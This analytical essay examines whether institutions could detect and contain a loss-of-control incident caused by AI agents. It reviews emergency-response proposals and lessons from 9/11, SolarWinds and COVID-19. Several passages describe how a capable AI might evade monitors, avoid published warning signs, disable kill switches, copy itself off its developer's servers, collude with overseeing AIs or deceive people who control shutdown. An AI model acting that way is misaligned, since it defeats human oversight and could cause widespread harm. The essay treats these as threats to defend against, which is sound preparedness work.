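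| There is a 50% chance that all 50 organisations share a blind spot. Otherwise each contact has a 10% chance of attracting attention | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵⁰ | 50% |

The gap between noticing a problem and understanding its cause matters most here. In the invented case, better alarms would not have helped the bank or the health agency much, because neither had a reason to suspect an AI agent.

Governments also lack a common framework for analysing loss of control, and there is no consensus on the best warning signs, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use.

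Shared blind spots are plausible because many organisations buy the same security products. In the last row of the table, each contact still has an average 5% chance of attracting attention, as in the first row. But the AI's chance of escaping notice rises from 8% to 50%, because one weakness may now let it past everybody.

The more contacts an AI makes, the harder it is for it to stay hidden. If it chooses the safest contacts and only one person in ten understands what they see, each contact has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. It would then have a 95% chance of remaining undetected after 50 contacts, but only about a 5% chance after 3,000, which it might need to pursue ambitions across a whole economy. However, it may have done great harm by the time somebody understands what they are seeing.

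The argument from discovery works well for level 1 agents, which do not usually choose their contacts to avoid attention. It is weaker at level 2, where a system could learn which organisations investigate. At level 3 the calculation is of very little use, because the AI might arrange every contact so that people see nothing unusual.

### One switch may be enough

One organisation can sometimes respond alone, without the joint action assumed in the response chain. The developer of the wholesaler's agent can cut off every copy without knowing about the police report or waiting for the health agency to agree.

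Organisations can also protect themselves without knowing who or what is attacking them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary engineering measures such as fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Under the "least privilege" rule in computer security, a user or program gets only the access its task requires. An invoicing agent that could not open cloud accounts or make payments would not have caused most of the trouble in the invented case.

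Stock exchanges already have similar protection. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes, and many people think automated trading played a part. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a sharp fall. Nobody has to establish first whether a human trader, a faulty program or an AI caused the fall.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason for putting defences where an attack arrives. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The recipient's email filter, browser and security training protect better because they deal with the email in context. People can also provide this kind of defence, as an open-source maintainer did in 2026 by refusing malicious code.

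Local defences are weak against an AI that can try elsewhere. If one cloud provider closes its account, the AI can open one with another provider. The developer can't shut it down if it is running on stolen weights. Stopping it then requires many organisations to act at about the same time, as companies and internet bodies did against the Conficker worm.

A developer that can stop many agents at once may find it hard to do so, because many other customers probably depend on the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike this concentration for another reason, which is that a flaw in a widely used model can expose every application that relies on it, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Using a greater variety of models limits the damage from a single flaw but also means that no single company can end the incident.

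A single switch is most useful at level 1, while developers still host the agents that cause trouble. At level 2, its value depends heavily on whether the weights have stayed secure and whether the company is willing to disrupt its customers. A level 3 system would probably disable the switch, or make it too damaging to use, before doing anything that might alarm people.

### AI for the defenders

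Defenders will also have capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can search a system for weaknesses and repair them before anyone attacks. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and found security problems more effectively. Defenders may also be able to examine the inside of a suspect model, which would give them evidence they could never get from a human suspect. During an incident involving several institutions, they could use AI to compare bank records, server logs and police reports that no team of people would have time to read.

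But AI alarms are not always reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One reason was that it based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A system that watches for rogue agents could fail similarly if its developers trained it on incidents people had already recognised.

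Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They are optimistic largely because this would give institutions time to adapt. But slow adoption could also mean a hospital or power company is still testing its defensive AI when an attacker is already using something better.

A more basic worry is that the defenders' AI might collude with the AI it is supposed to watch. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks people can design systems to avoid this. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals and proposed thinking of it as a large collection of services that do particular tasks. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adapts part of that report to argue that collusion among very capable question-answering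 systems "can readily be avoided". He looks for conditions in which even a selfish AI would lose by colluding.

A large and varied group of AIs offers much more protection against a plot than two AIs that check each other. Suppose a plot needs 20 separate AI systems to stay silent, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The probability that they all stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the 20 systems are copies of one model, however, they may all make the same choice, and the probability of silence could be as high as 90%.

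Drexler's claim is about systems designed with the risk of collusion in mind. The agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in could use tools and exchange messages, so they were very different from his question-answering systems. Their behaviour shows that companies were not keeping to his conditions by default, but it does not refute his claim. At level 1, defenders can still check their AI's output against the original records. At level 2, they would increasingly have to rely on different AI systems to check each other, so the design of those systems would become crucial. If only one level 3 system existed, defenders would have nothing comparable to use against it.

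### Dispersed or central control

Narayanan and Kapoor call their general strategy resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They want several regulators instead of one, competition among AI developers, and wide access to AI for defence. If one agency overlooks a problem or one company's protections fail, others may still cope. On this view, the divisions between institutions are partly a source of safety, though pessimists see them as a weakness.

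They admit that defending against a superintelligent AI would require humanity to unite and put AI under central control, and that some of the measures they recommend, such as releasing models openly, could make such an AI harder to contain. They accept this risk because they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Their case is therefore mainly about levels 1 and 2. Someone who thinks level 3 is likely could agree with almost everything they say about circuit breakers and email filters and still reject their strategy.

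*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI changes society slowly at first, it may not keep behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, but it does not show when the change would speed up or whether institutions would fail to keep pace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee.

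In slides about the essay, Narayanan answered a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The essay calls for early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and more technical expertise in government. Several of these would strengthen the first steps of the response chain, but institutions would have to put them in place before an incident began.

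## The case that they could only with plans made in advance

People who hold the middle position think institutions already have most of what they need. The wholesaler's bank can freeze payments, the cloud providers can stop servers, and the developer can look up what the agent did. But nobody has agreed who calls whom, who acts first and what evidence to keep. Without a plan, strangers would have to settle all this during the emergency.

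### Why nobody prepares together

Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, makes this case in the most detail in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). He starts with the safety policies of frontier developers, which concentrate on prevention. Companies test what a model can do, decide whether to release it and restrict how people use it. He agrees that prevention should come first, but doubts that even 99% reliability would be enough. If 100 dangerous situations arise and prevention stops each one with an independent probability of 0.99, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

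The triggers in these policies govern decisions inside one company and deal with each hazard separately. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches the High or Critical level. Mengesha imagines a model that copies itself out of its developer's servers but then fails to improve itself. How dangerous that model would be is hard to say, and he finds no explicit trigger or response for it in current policies.

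No one has authority over everyone whose help a response would need, so each organisation has to act on a guess about what the others will do.

Joint preparation could replace these guesses, but it is hard to fund. Suppose a cloud provider spends $10 million a year on emergency staff, and this saves ten organisations, including the provider, $2 million each. Together they save $20 million, but the provider is $8 million worse off, so it would rather wait for somebody else to pay. Mengesha adds that companies often prefer to stay vague about when they would act, to preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

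Mengesha supports the argument with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. He attributes this to each player expecting less from the others. His remedy would give institutions more information about each other's intentions, but not about how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so the experiments support his account of the problem better than they support his remedy.

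Other fields have had decades to build trust and common procedures. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain warning signs within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to settle on terms during an accident. Mengesha thinks AI may leave too little time to learn this way, because each mistake could do more harm and allow less time to respond.

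### One filing in the registry

He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and arrange exercises.

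Suppose the panel chooses a scenario like the wholesaler's case, in which an agent rents servers from several companies under different names. The second cloud provider files this plan:

- **If** a developer confirms that its agent is using our servers without permission,
- **then** we will stop the servers within an hour and delete their contents after a day.
- **Resources:** two engineers on call at all times.

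The developer files a plan to investigate as soon as a cloud provider reports suspicious activity. The provider's plan is to wait for the developer to confirm the problem. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but a reviewer who reads them side by side can see that neither will start. The reviewer also notices that the provider would delete evidence that investigators might need to establish the cause.

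Under its revised plan, the provider will report an account that shows agreed warning signs, freeze the servers if the developer does not answer within four hours, and keep a copy of their contents for 90 days. The authority tests this in an exercise on a Sunday and discovers that nobody answers the developer's emergency number. The failure is embarrassing, but it does less harm in an exercise than it would in a real incident.

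A registry in only the wholesaler's country would still leave out the foreign health agency. Mengesha thinks a global system is unrealistic for now because governments distrust each other and want to hide their capabilities. He would start with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries or trials in one industry, and design the procedures so they could be connected later.

Participants could receive public computing power, government contracts or lighter regulation in return for good plans. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. A basic version of the registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The registry is still a proposal, so the case for it rests on reasoning and comparisons with other fields.

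### The first day under each proposal

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an earlier plan for the US government, covers three scenarios: an AI that speeds up AI research until its developer loses control, a foreign state that steals a model's weights, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons. In the first scenario, worried employees don't know whom to tell. If they reach an official, that official may not know whom to tell either, or may not understand why an AI that is good at AI research is an emergency.

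Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors inside the companies and a dedicated emergency office. Within 48 hours of a warning, the government would stop development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and assemble AI and national security experts. These are good measures if the system is still inside one company. Wasil and colleagues concede that the government has few options once someone has stolen or released the weights. Some of their analysis is out of date because it assumed reporting rules under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

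RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials might never start even an excellent plan. RAND recommended common criteria for detecting an incident, agreed steps for raising the alarm, regular training exercises, and fast, flexible ways to contain a system. RAND also warned that containment might fail if the AI had already gained control of significant resources.

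The playbook by Stix and colleagues begins earlier, when a company decides what an agent may do. Stix and colleagues apply the least-privilege rule and also consider where the agent will work and what it could affect there. Such limits are useful even when nobody knows exactly how capable the agent is.

Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause loss of control when something goes wrong. Even if researchers solved alignment and could make AI pursue the goals people intend, an ordinary malfunction could set off a disaster. They therefore want broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out, along with tests, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do.

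Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes of severity, with different measures for accidental and adversarial loss of control. In Class 0, people might use automatic kill switches or isolate a particular system. In Class 1, they might shut down parts of a national network or deny the AI computing power. In Class 2, governments might cut off electricity or separate countries' infrastructure, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

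For accidents, he favours circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. For a hostile AI, he wants officials to authorise measures that contain it first and stay in place until people have removed the threat.

He leaves detection and verification out of his framework, but argues that the response should work even when they work poorly. That is difficult because somebody has to decide which kind of incident it is. A circuit breaker that resets after ten minutes may be ideal for trading agents stuck in a loop, but a hostile system could wait until it resets.

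The proposals so far deal mainly with stopping an incident. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) focus more on what governments could agree on afterwards. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, they argue that a binding global agreement is close to impossible at present, because the United States has little reason to accept international limits on its AI industry and China would not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights. A crisis might make both more willing to cooperate.

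Their case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks, and WannaCry led to stronger national cyber authorities. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed. They conclude that reform after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. However, this is evidence about making rules after a disaster, which is easier than coordinating during one. Three cases are also too few to establish how often a crisis leads to useful reform.

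Governments could still prepare some measures that would help immediately. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving AI safety and security institutes a formal role in a crisis, defining when emergency powers begin, and setting up direct contacts between rival governments. They also recommend drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly.

| Proposal | What would be ready on the first day | Steps it would help most |
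|---|---|---|
| Mengesha | Compatible plans from companies and agencies, tested in exercises | Share, decide, act |
| Wasil and colleagues | A hotline, inspectors, an emergency office and a list of actions for the first 48 hours | Notice, share, decide |
| RAND | Common warning criteria, steps for raising the alarm and containment measures | Notice, decide, act |
| Stix and colleagues | Agents with limited access and a broad emergency plan | Notice, act |
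| Gruetzemacher | Circuit breakers and a graded list of emergency measures | Act, keep up |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Institutes with crisis powers, contacts between governments and draft treaties | Share, decide |

None of these plans does much for attribution. In the earlier calculation, where each step had a probability of 0.8, the whole response succeeded about 26% of the time. Suppose planning raises the probability for sharing, deciding and acting to 0.95. The result is

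0.8³ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.44.

That is a large improvement, but the response would still fail more often than it succeeded. The numbers are invented, and a good plan might also help with the other three steps. But faster decisions help little if nobody notices the incident or the AI adapts to the response.

### What countries have prepared

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared public evidence of preparations in 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, which counted how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" of various kinds by the end of August 2026.

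| Arrangement | Countries |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring AI risks | 16 of 24 |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controlling deployment, including suspending or withdrawing a system | 5 of 24 |

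Many more countries have arrangements for monitoring AI risks than for responding to an incident. High-income countries are better prepared overall, but their strengths differ.

The 40% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. To be counted, a country needed an emergency plan that covered AI, some arrangement for coordination, recovery or review, and at least one exercise or real response since 2024. A country could therefore qualify without a formal arrangement between its agencies, or without ever holding an exercise. The cross-border requirements were stricter in one respect, because a country had to have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario.

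However, the comparison may understate what countries could do. It excluded general cybersecurity rules that did not mention AI, and countries may have plans they have not published. An agency that has practised for ordinary cyberattacks might handle a level 1 agent quite well under its normal procedures. The comparison did not test whether those procedures would work at level 2.

China, one of the 24 countries, already has a general emergency system that AI could fit into. Its Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents, and provides for prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In July 2026 the chair's statement from China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference called for similar measures for AI: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to the World Internet Conference,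 the statement also called for international mechanisms to manage a crisis.

If officials extended an existing system, they would not have to invent a chain of command. But China's law gives local governments much of the responsibility for emergencies, which suits a flood better than an AI agent running on servers in several provinces and abroad. In addition, the chair's statement is a call for action, so it does not show that such a system for AI is ready.

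### How the plans could fail

Mengesha accepts the risk that a plan may be useless because the real incident looks nothing like the scenario. A narrow set of scenarios could miss a new kind of incident, while a very broad set could make serious preparation impossible. Institutions might also become overconfident because they have a plan on file.

His reply draws on Robust Decision Making, a method that tests a strategy against hundreds of possible futures, instead of choosing the most likely one, to find measures that work reasonably well in many of them. For example, a rule that a cloud provider freezes a suspicious server and keeps a copy of its contents is useful whether the customer is a thief, a foreign spy or a stray AI agent. Gruetzemacher similarly plans around what an AI would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. His measures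 therefore depend less on predicting exactly what the AI will do.

This is a good reply for the first hours of a level 1 incident, but it is less convincing when the response itself could do great harm. Cutting off electricity might work against many kinds of AI, but it would also endanger people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food and medicine supplies and power systems in advance, partly so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they had to.

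Companies may also refuse to bind themselves, or file impressive plans that they don't intend to follow. Voluntary measures, such as the ten practices that US agencies published in October 2026, avoid a dispute over binding commitments, but companies can ignore them. Mengesha hopes that bonds and other incentives would make promises more credible.

Bonds would work best for measures that cost companies little. If freezing an account costs a cloud provider $5,000, the threat of losing a $100,000 bond should be enough. But if withdrawing a popular model would cost its developer $500 million, refusing would still be cheaper, even if the developer were certain to lose a $100 million bond. For expensive measures, somebody would need the legal power to order them, or the company would have to care about more than the immediate cost.

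Mengesha argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. He may well be right about exercises, which can reveal that nobody answers the phone even when no one has made a binding promise. His argument is less clearly right for untested written plans. If a hospital relies on a developer's promise to provide a replacement model within an hour, and the developer can't do it, the hospital may be worse off than if it had made its own arrangements.

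Finally, a published plan could help the AI. A level 2 system that knew the provider's warning signs could avoid them, and if it knew about the four-hour deadline, it could move its copies after three hours. Mengesha would publish the scenarios but restrict access to the detailed responses. This would help against an outsider, but AI agents increasingly work inside the companies that would hold these documents, and one with access to an employee's email might find the responses there without breaking into the registry.

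Gruetzemacher sees an advantage in letting an AI know that people are prepared. If it can't tell whether an attempt to take control would succeed, it may not try. This kind of deterrence is barely relevant to the wholesaler's agent, which was only trying to collect invoices. It might deter a level 2 system that made long-term plans, although such a system could also respond by hiding for longer or attacking the safeguards first.

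Secrecy and deterrence are partly compatible. Governments could announce that they can isolate a data centre but keep secret when they would do it and which staff would carry it out. Some protections should work even when the AI knows all about them. Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine can act, and physical controls that let people cut off power. An AI can know how a power switch works without being able to reach it, but it may still be able to persuade or deceive someone who can.

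## Past failures to act together: September 11, SolarWinds and COVID-19

Governments have faced several emergencies in which the evidence was spread across many organisations. Official inquiries have reconstructed three of them in enough detail to show which step of the response chain failed: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the SolarWinds computer intrusion of 2020 and the first months of COVID-19. The threats came from people and a virus, so these cases are at best evidence about level 1.

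### September 11

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. US intelligence had noticed two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, about 20 months earlier. *The System Was Blinking Red* and *Foresight-and Hindsight*, two chapters of the official 9/11 Commission report, trace what happened to this information. The commission found ten missed opportunities between January 2000 and August 2001. The table shows the main events involving the two men.

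| Date | Who knew what | What went wrong | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1999 | The NSA had intercepted messages about men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and officials suspected an "operational cadre" | The NSA waited for another agency to ask who they were, although its own database could have supplied Nawaf's surname | Share |
| January 2000 | The CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa and watched him meet other suspects in Kuala Lumpur | It did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI, and on 15 January both men landed in Los Angeles | Share |
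| March 2000 | The CIA received a cable saying that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | Several people opened the cable, but nobody did anything about it | Notice |
| January 2001 | A source told the CIA that a planner of the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, had been at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | The FBI's main Cole investigators did not find out until after September 11 | Share |
| 11 June 2001 | A CIA analyst knew about al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's flight | He met the FBI's Cole investigators and mentioned neither | Share |
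| 24 August 2001 | Officials put both men on the watchlist | Al-Mihdhar had returned to the United States on 4 July | Act |
| 28 August 2001 | An FBI analyst asked the New York office to find al-Mihdhar | She marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days | Decide |

The meeting in June shows how easily the information was lost. The FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", showed the investigators photographs from Kuala Lumpur. They asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane didn't know. The CIA analyst knew much more but later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Two days after the meeting, al-Mihdhar received a new US visa.

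No one was responsible for the case as a whole. CIA desk officers did not follow a suspect from beginning to end, so the officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur trip had moved on by the time the March cable arrived. A CIA official described his agency as playing "zone defense", meaning he worried about South-East Asia and left the United States to others. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no attending doctor makes sure they work as a team.

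Two other leads came from inside the FBI. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent headquarters a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He suggested that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and check applicants' visas. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks.

In August the FBI's Minneapolis office began to investigate Zacarias Moussaoui, a Frenchman who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and an agent there replied that this was not going to happen. On 23 August the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, received a briefing called "Islamic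 Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered the case an FBI matter and did not raise it with the White House. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until September 11.

Meanwhile, senior officials were receiving urgent but vague warnings of a large attack, probably overseas. Agencies that worked abroad had what one White House official called a "playbook". They closed embassies, moved ships and asked foreign governments to detain suspects. Domestic agencies had no such plan. At a meeting on 5 July, their representatives understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary to pass on but never received one.

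This contrast is good evidence for planning ahead, because the same government responded much better where it had already worked out what to do. However, the threats abroad were also more specific, so the plans may not explain all of the difference.

### What the law forbade

Some of these officials withheld information because they thought the law required it. In many cases they were wrong.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required agencies to get permission from a special court before spying on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Courts decided that the primary purpose of this surveillance had to be foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. The Justice Department concluded that officials could brief prosecutors on what they found, but that prosecutors could not direct the surveillance.

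In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures that required officials to share intelligence with prosecutors and regulated how to do it. The procedures did not restrict what one FBI agent could tell another. But according to the 9/11 Commission, an office in the department made itself the gatekeeper for all such information, and the FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Agents began to believe that they could not give any information from intelligence surveillance to colleagues on criminal cases. Many later thought this supposed ban covered all intelligence, however an agency had obtained it. These barriers became known as "the wall".

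The mistake kept one of the Cole investigators out of the search for al-Mihdhar. He read the request to find al-Mihdhar in late August and wanted to help, but Jane told him that he had to stay out of it and destroy his copy because he worked on criminal cases. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The job went instead to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The 9/11 Commission found that the investigator could have joined the search under the existing Cole investigation, and that the NSA had already approved giving him its information.

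There were also real restrictions. The NSA required permission before criminal investigators could see many of its reports on bin Laden. Court rules protected evidence that prosecutors had presented to a grand jury, but FBI offices applied these rules to much more. Agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop but doubted that they had enough evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant. A warrant under the 1978 law required probable cause that he was working for a foreign power. French officials had linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not think that was enough.

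Even there, better information sharing might have solved the legal problem without a change in the law. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with the authorities, recognised Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The Commission thought his identification would have been enough to get the search approved.

### The hindsight objection

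All these clues are easy to see now because everyone knows which ones mattered. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this point about Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, which surprised the United States despite many warnings. In a passage the 9/11 Commission quotes, she wrote that "a signal is always crystal clear" after an attack. Beforehand, it is one of many signals and could mean several things.

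Richard Posner, a US federal judge, used a similar argument against the Commission. Naughton's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report* quotes his objection that missed opportunities do not prove that the system was at fault. The attackers may have been lucky or skilful, and nobody can protect every target from people who are willing to die. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) explains that Posner thought governments had probably already done as much as they could to prevent such attacks. He expected some reforms to create new problems. According to the Hoover Institution, he also thought that the Commission had exaggerated the benefits of central control over intelligence.

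Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that warnings about terrorism numbered at least in the tens of thousands. If there were 100,000 warnings and ten concerned the real plot, an analyst who flagged 90% of the relevant warnings and only 1% of the others would flag 9 relevant warnings and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged warnings would be worth pursuing.

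But the same calculation also shows why agencies should compare what they know. Suppose that a second agency checks the warnings against its own records with the same accuracy, and that its errors are independent of the analyst's. If they investigate only the warnings that both have flagged, they are left with

10 × 0.9² ≈ 8 relevant warnings and 99,990 × 0.01² ≈ 10 irrelevant ones.

Nearly half of their leads would now be good. The accuracy figures are invented, and two agencies that share assumptions would make many of the same mistakes. Still, the amount of noise is not only an excuse for missing something but also a reason to combine records.

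The 9/11 Commission also answered the objection directly, by pointing to the methods US intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts imagined how an enemy might attack, listed the signs that would reveal the plan, looked for those signs and strengthened the defences. The Commission concluded that agencies had "not really tried" these methods against al-Qaeda, so the methods themselves had not failed. Aviation officials had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 and judged it unlikely, but the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks, had not analysed how terrorists might use a plane as a weapon. If it had, suspicious people taking lessons on large jets would have been an obvious sign to look for, and both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have stood out.

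Some of the evidence also came from before the attacks, so hindsight could not have influenced it. Separate reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 found that officials were not sharing information as the 1995 procedures intended. The Cole investigator complained about the wall two weeks before September 11.

Posner's objection is much stronger against the claim that better information sharing would have prevented the attacks. The Commission also thought that watchlisting the two men would probably not have been enough by itself, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other members could not enter the country. Finding them in late August would have taken luck as well as skill. Their arrest or publicity about Moussaoui might have derailed the plot, but nobody can know.

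The objection also applies to the Commission's proposed reforms, which included a national intelligence director and a single counterterrorism centre. Falkenrath's (2004) review, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, praised the Commission's history of the attacks but argued that the recommendations did not follow from that history. Readers can therefore reasonably accept the Commission's account of how sharing broke down while remaining unsure what would have fixed it.

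### SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds case, the agencies had almost nothing to share for most of the attack. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets organisations monitor their own computer networks. The account in GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives this sequence:

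- **As early as January 2019:** Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service enter SolarWinds' network. They later test whether they can add code to Orion.
- **February 2020:** They put malicious code into a file that will go out with Orion updates.
- **Late March to early June 2020:** Customers can download the tampered updates. SolarWinds does not know that anything is wrong.
- **November 2020:** A private cybersecurity firm finds evidence of the attack, and makes it public in December.
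- **13 December 2020:** CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected systems.
- **16 December 2020:** The US government announces a joint group to coordinate its response.
- **5 January 2021:** The agencies say that the attackers are probably Russian.
- **15 April 2021:** They name the Foreign Intelligence Service.

About eight months passed between the first tampered update and its discovery. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received one of these updates, but that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

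The code helped the hackers stay hidden. It did nothing for about two weeks after a customer installed it, then gathered information about the customer's network and contacted the hackers' servers. The hackers could then spy on only the customers they chose. They also used genuine accounts and passwords, as the wholesaler's agent does.

This case is evidence against the argument that an intruder in many organisations will soon be discovered. If each of 100 victims had an independent 5% chance of discovering the intrusion in those eight months, the chance that none of them did would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 1% each, it would be about 37%. The 1% figure fits this case better, though one attack can't establish the true rate. The victims' chances were also not independent, because they all trusted updates from the same company. Someone did eventually find the hackers, but later than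 the argument would lead us to expect.

The response was much quicker once people knew what to look for. CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected systems more than three weeks before the government said who was probably responsible. This supports the optimists' claim that defenders can sometimes act without attribution. Officials told GAO that information from private companies had helped them see the scale of the attack and respond quickly.

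Sharing information was still difficult. Law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies had different rules about secret information, and officials had no shared channel except email. An intelligence official said people were passing on information by hand when this should have been automatic. Contracts could also prevent technology companies from telling the government what they knew about attacks on its systems.

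Many agencies lacked the records they needed. Some kept their logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. When CISA issued its order on 13 December, an agency with a 180-day limit would have had logs going back only to mid-June. The tampered updates were no longer available by mid-June, so the record of the original break-in could already have been deleted. Of the 12 agencies that described their lessons to GAO, eight said gaps in their logs or network data had kept them from responding quickly.

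Getting the hackers out took much longer than disconnecting Orion. In June 2021 CISA was still helping several agencies remove them, and in January 2022 GAO warned that they might have left hidden ways back in. In terms of the response chain, the agencies failed to notice the attack for months, acted promptly once a company told them about it, and then struggled to confirm that the hackers no longer had access.

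### COVID-19

The warning about COVID-19 came early. On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization's office in China found a notice about "viral pneumonia" cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. According to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021), WHO staff also saw a media report about the cases through ProMED, which monitors disease outbreaks.

The next question was whether the disease could spread between people, which is roughly the equivalent of attribution for a new virus. WHO warned that it might, and on 21 January said there was evidence that it did. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response, thought WHO should have told countries sooner that the disease could spread between people, rather than only that it might.

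WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January to consider declaring an international emergency, the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, but WHO did not declare one until 30 January. The Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. If infections doubled every five days, for example, they would have roughly tripled during the eight-day delay (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

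Other governments then lost more time. Several countries had cases by the end of January. According to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*, the Panel said that any country with a likely case should have begun containment immediately, and that countries had not done so. The Panel also thought that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January.

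*How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a commentary from the British health service body SPS, points out that most countries waited to act until COVID-19 was spreading widely inside their own borders. By the end of March 2020, the virus had spread across much of the world and WHO was calling the outbreak a pandemic.

Hindsight makes the early decisions look easier than they were. On 22 January the committee had only just learned that people were infecting each other, and declaring an emergency unnecessarily could have damaged trade and travel. Governments had much less excuse in February. By then WHO had published the warning and formally declared an emergency, so they no longer had to find the warning among thousands of others.

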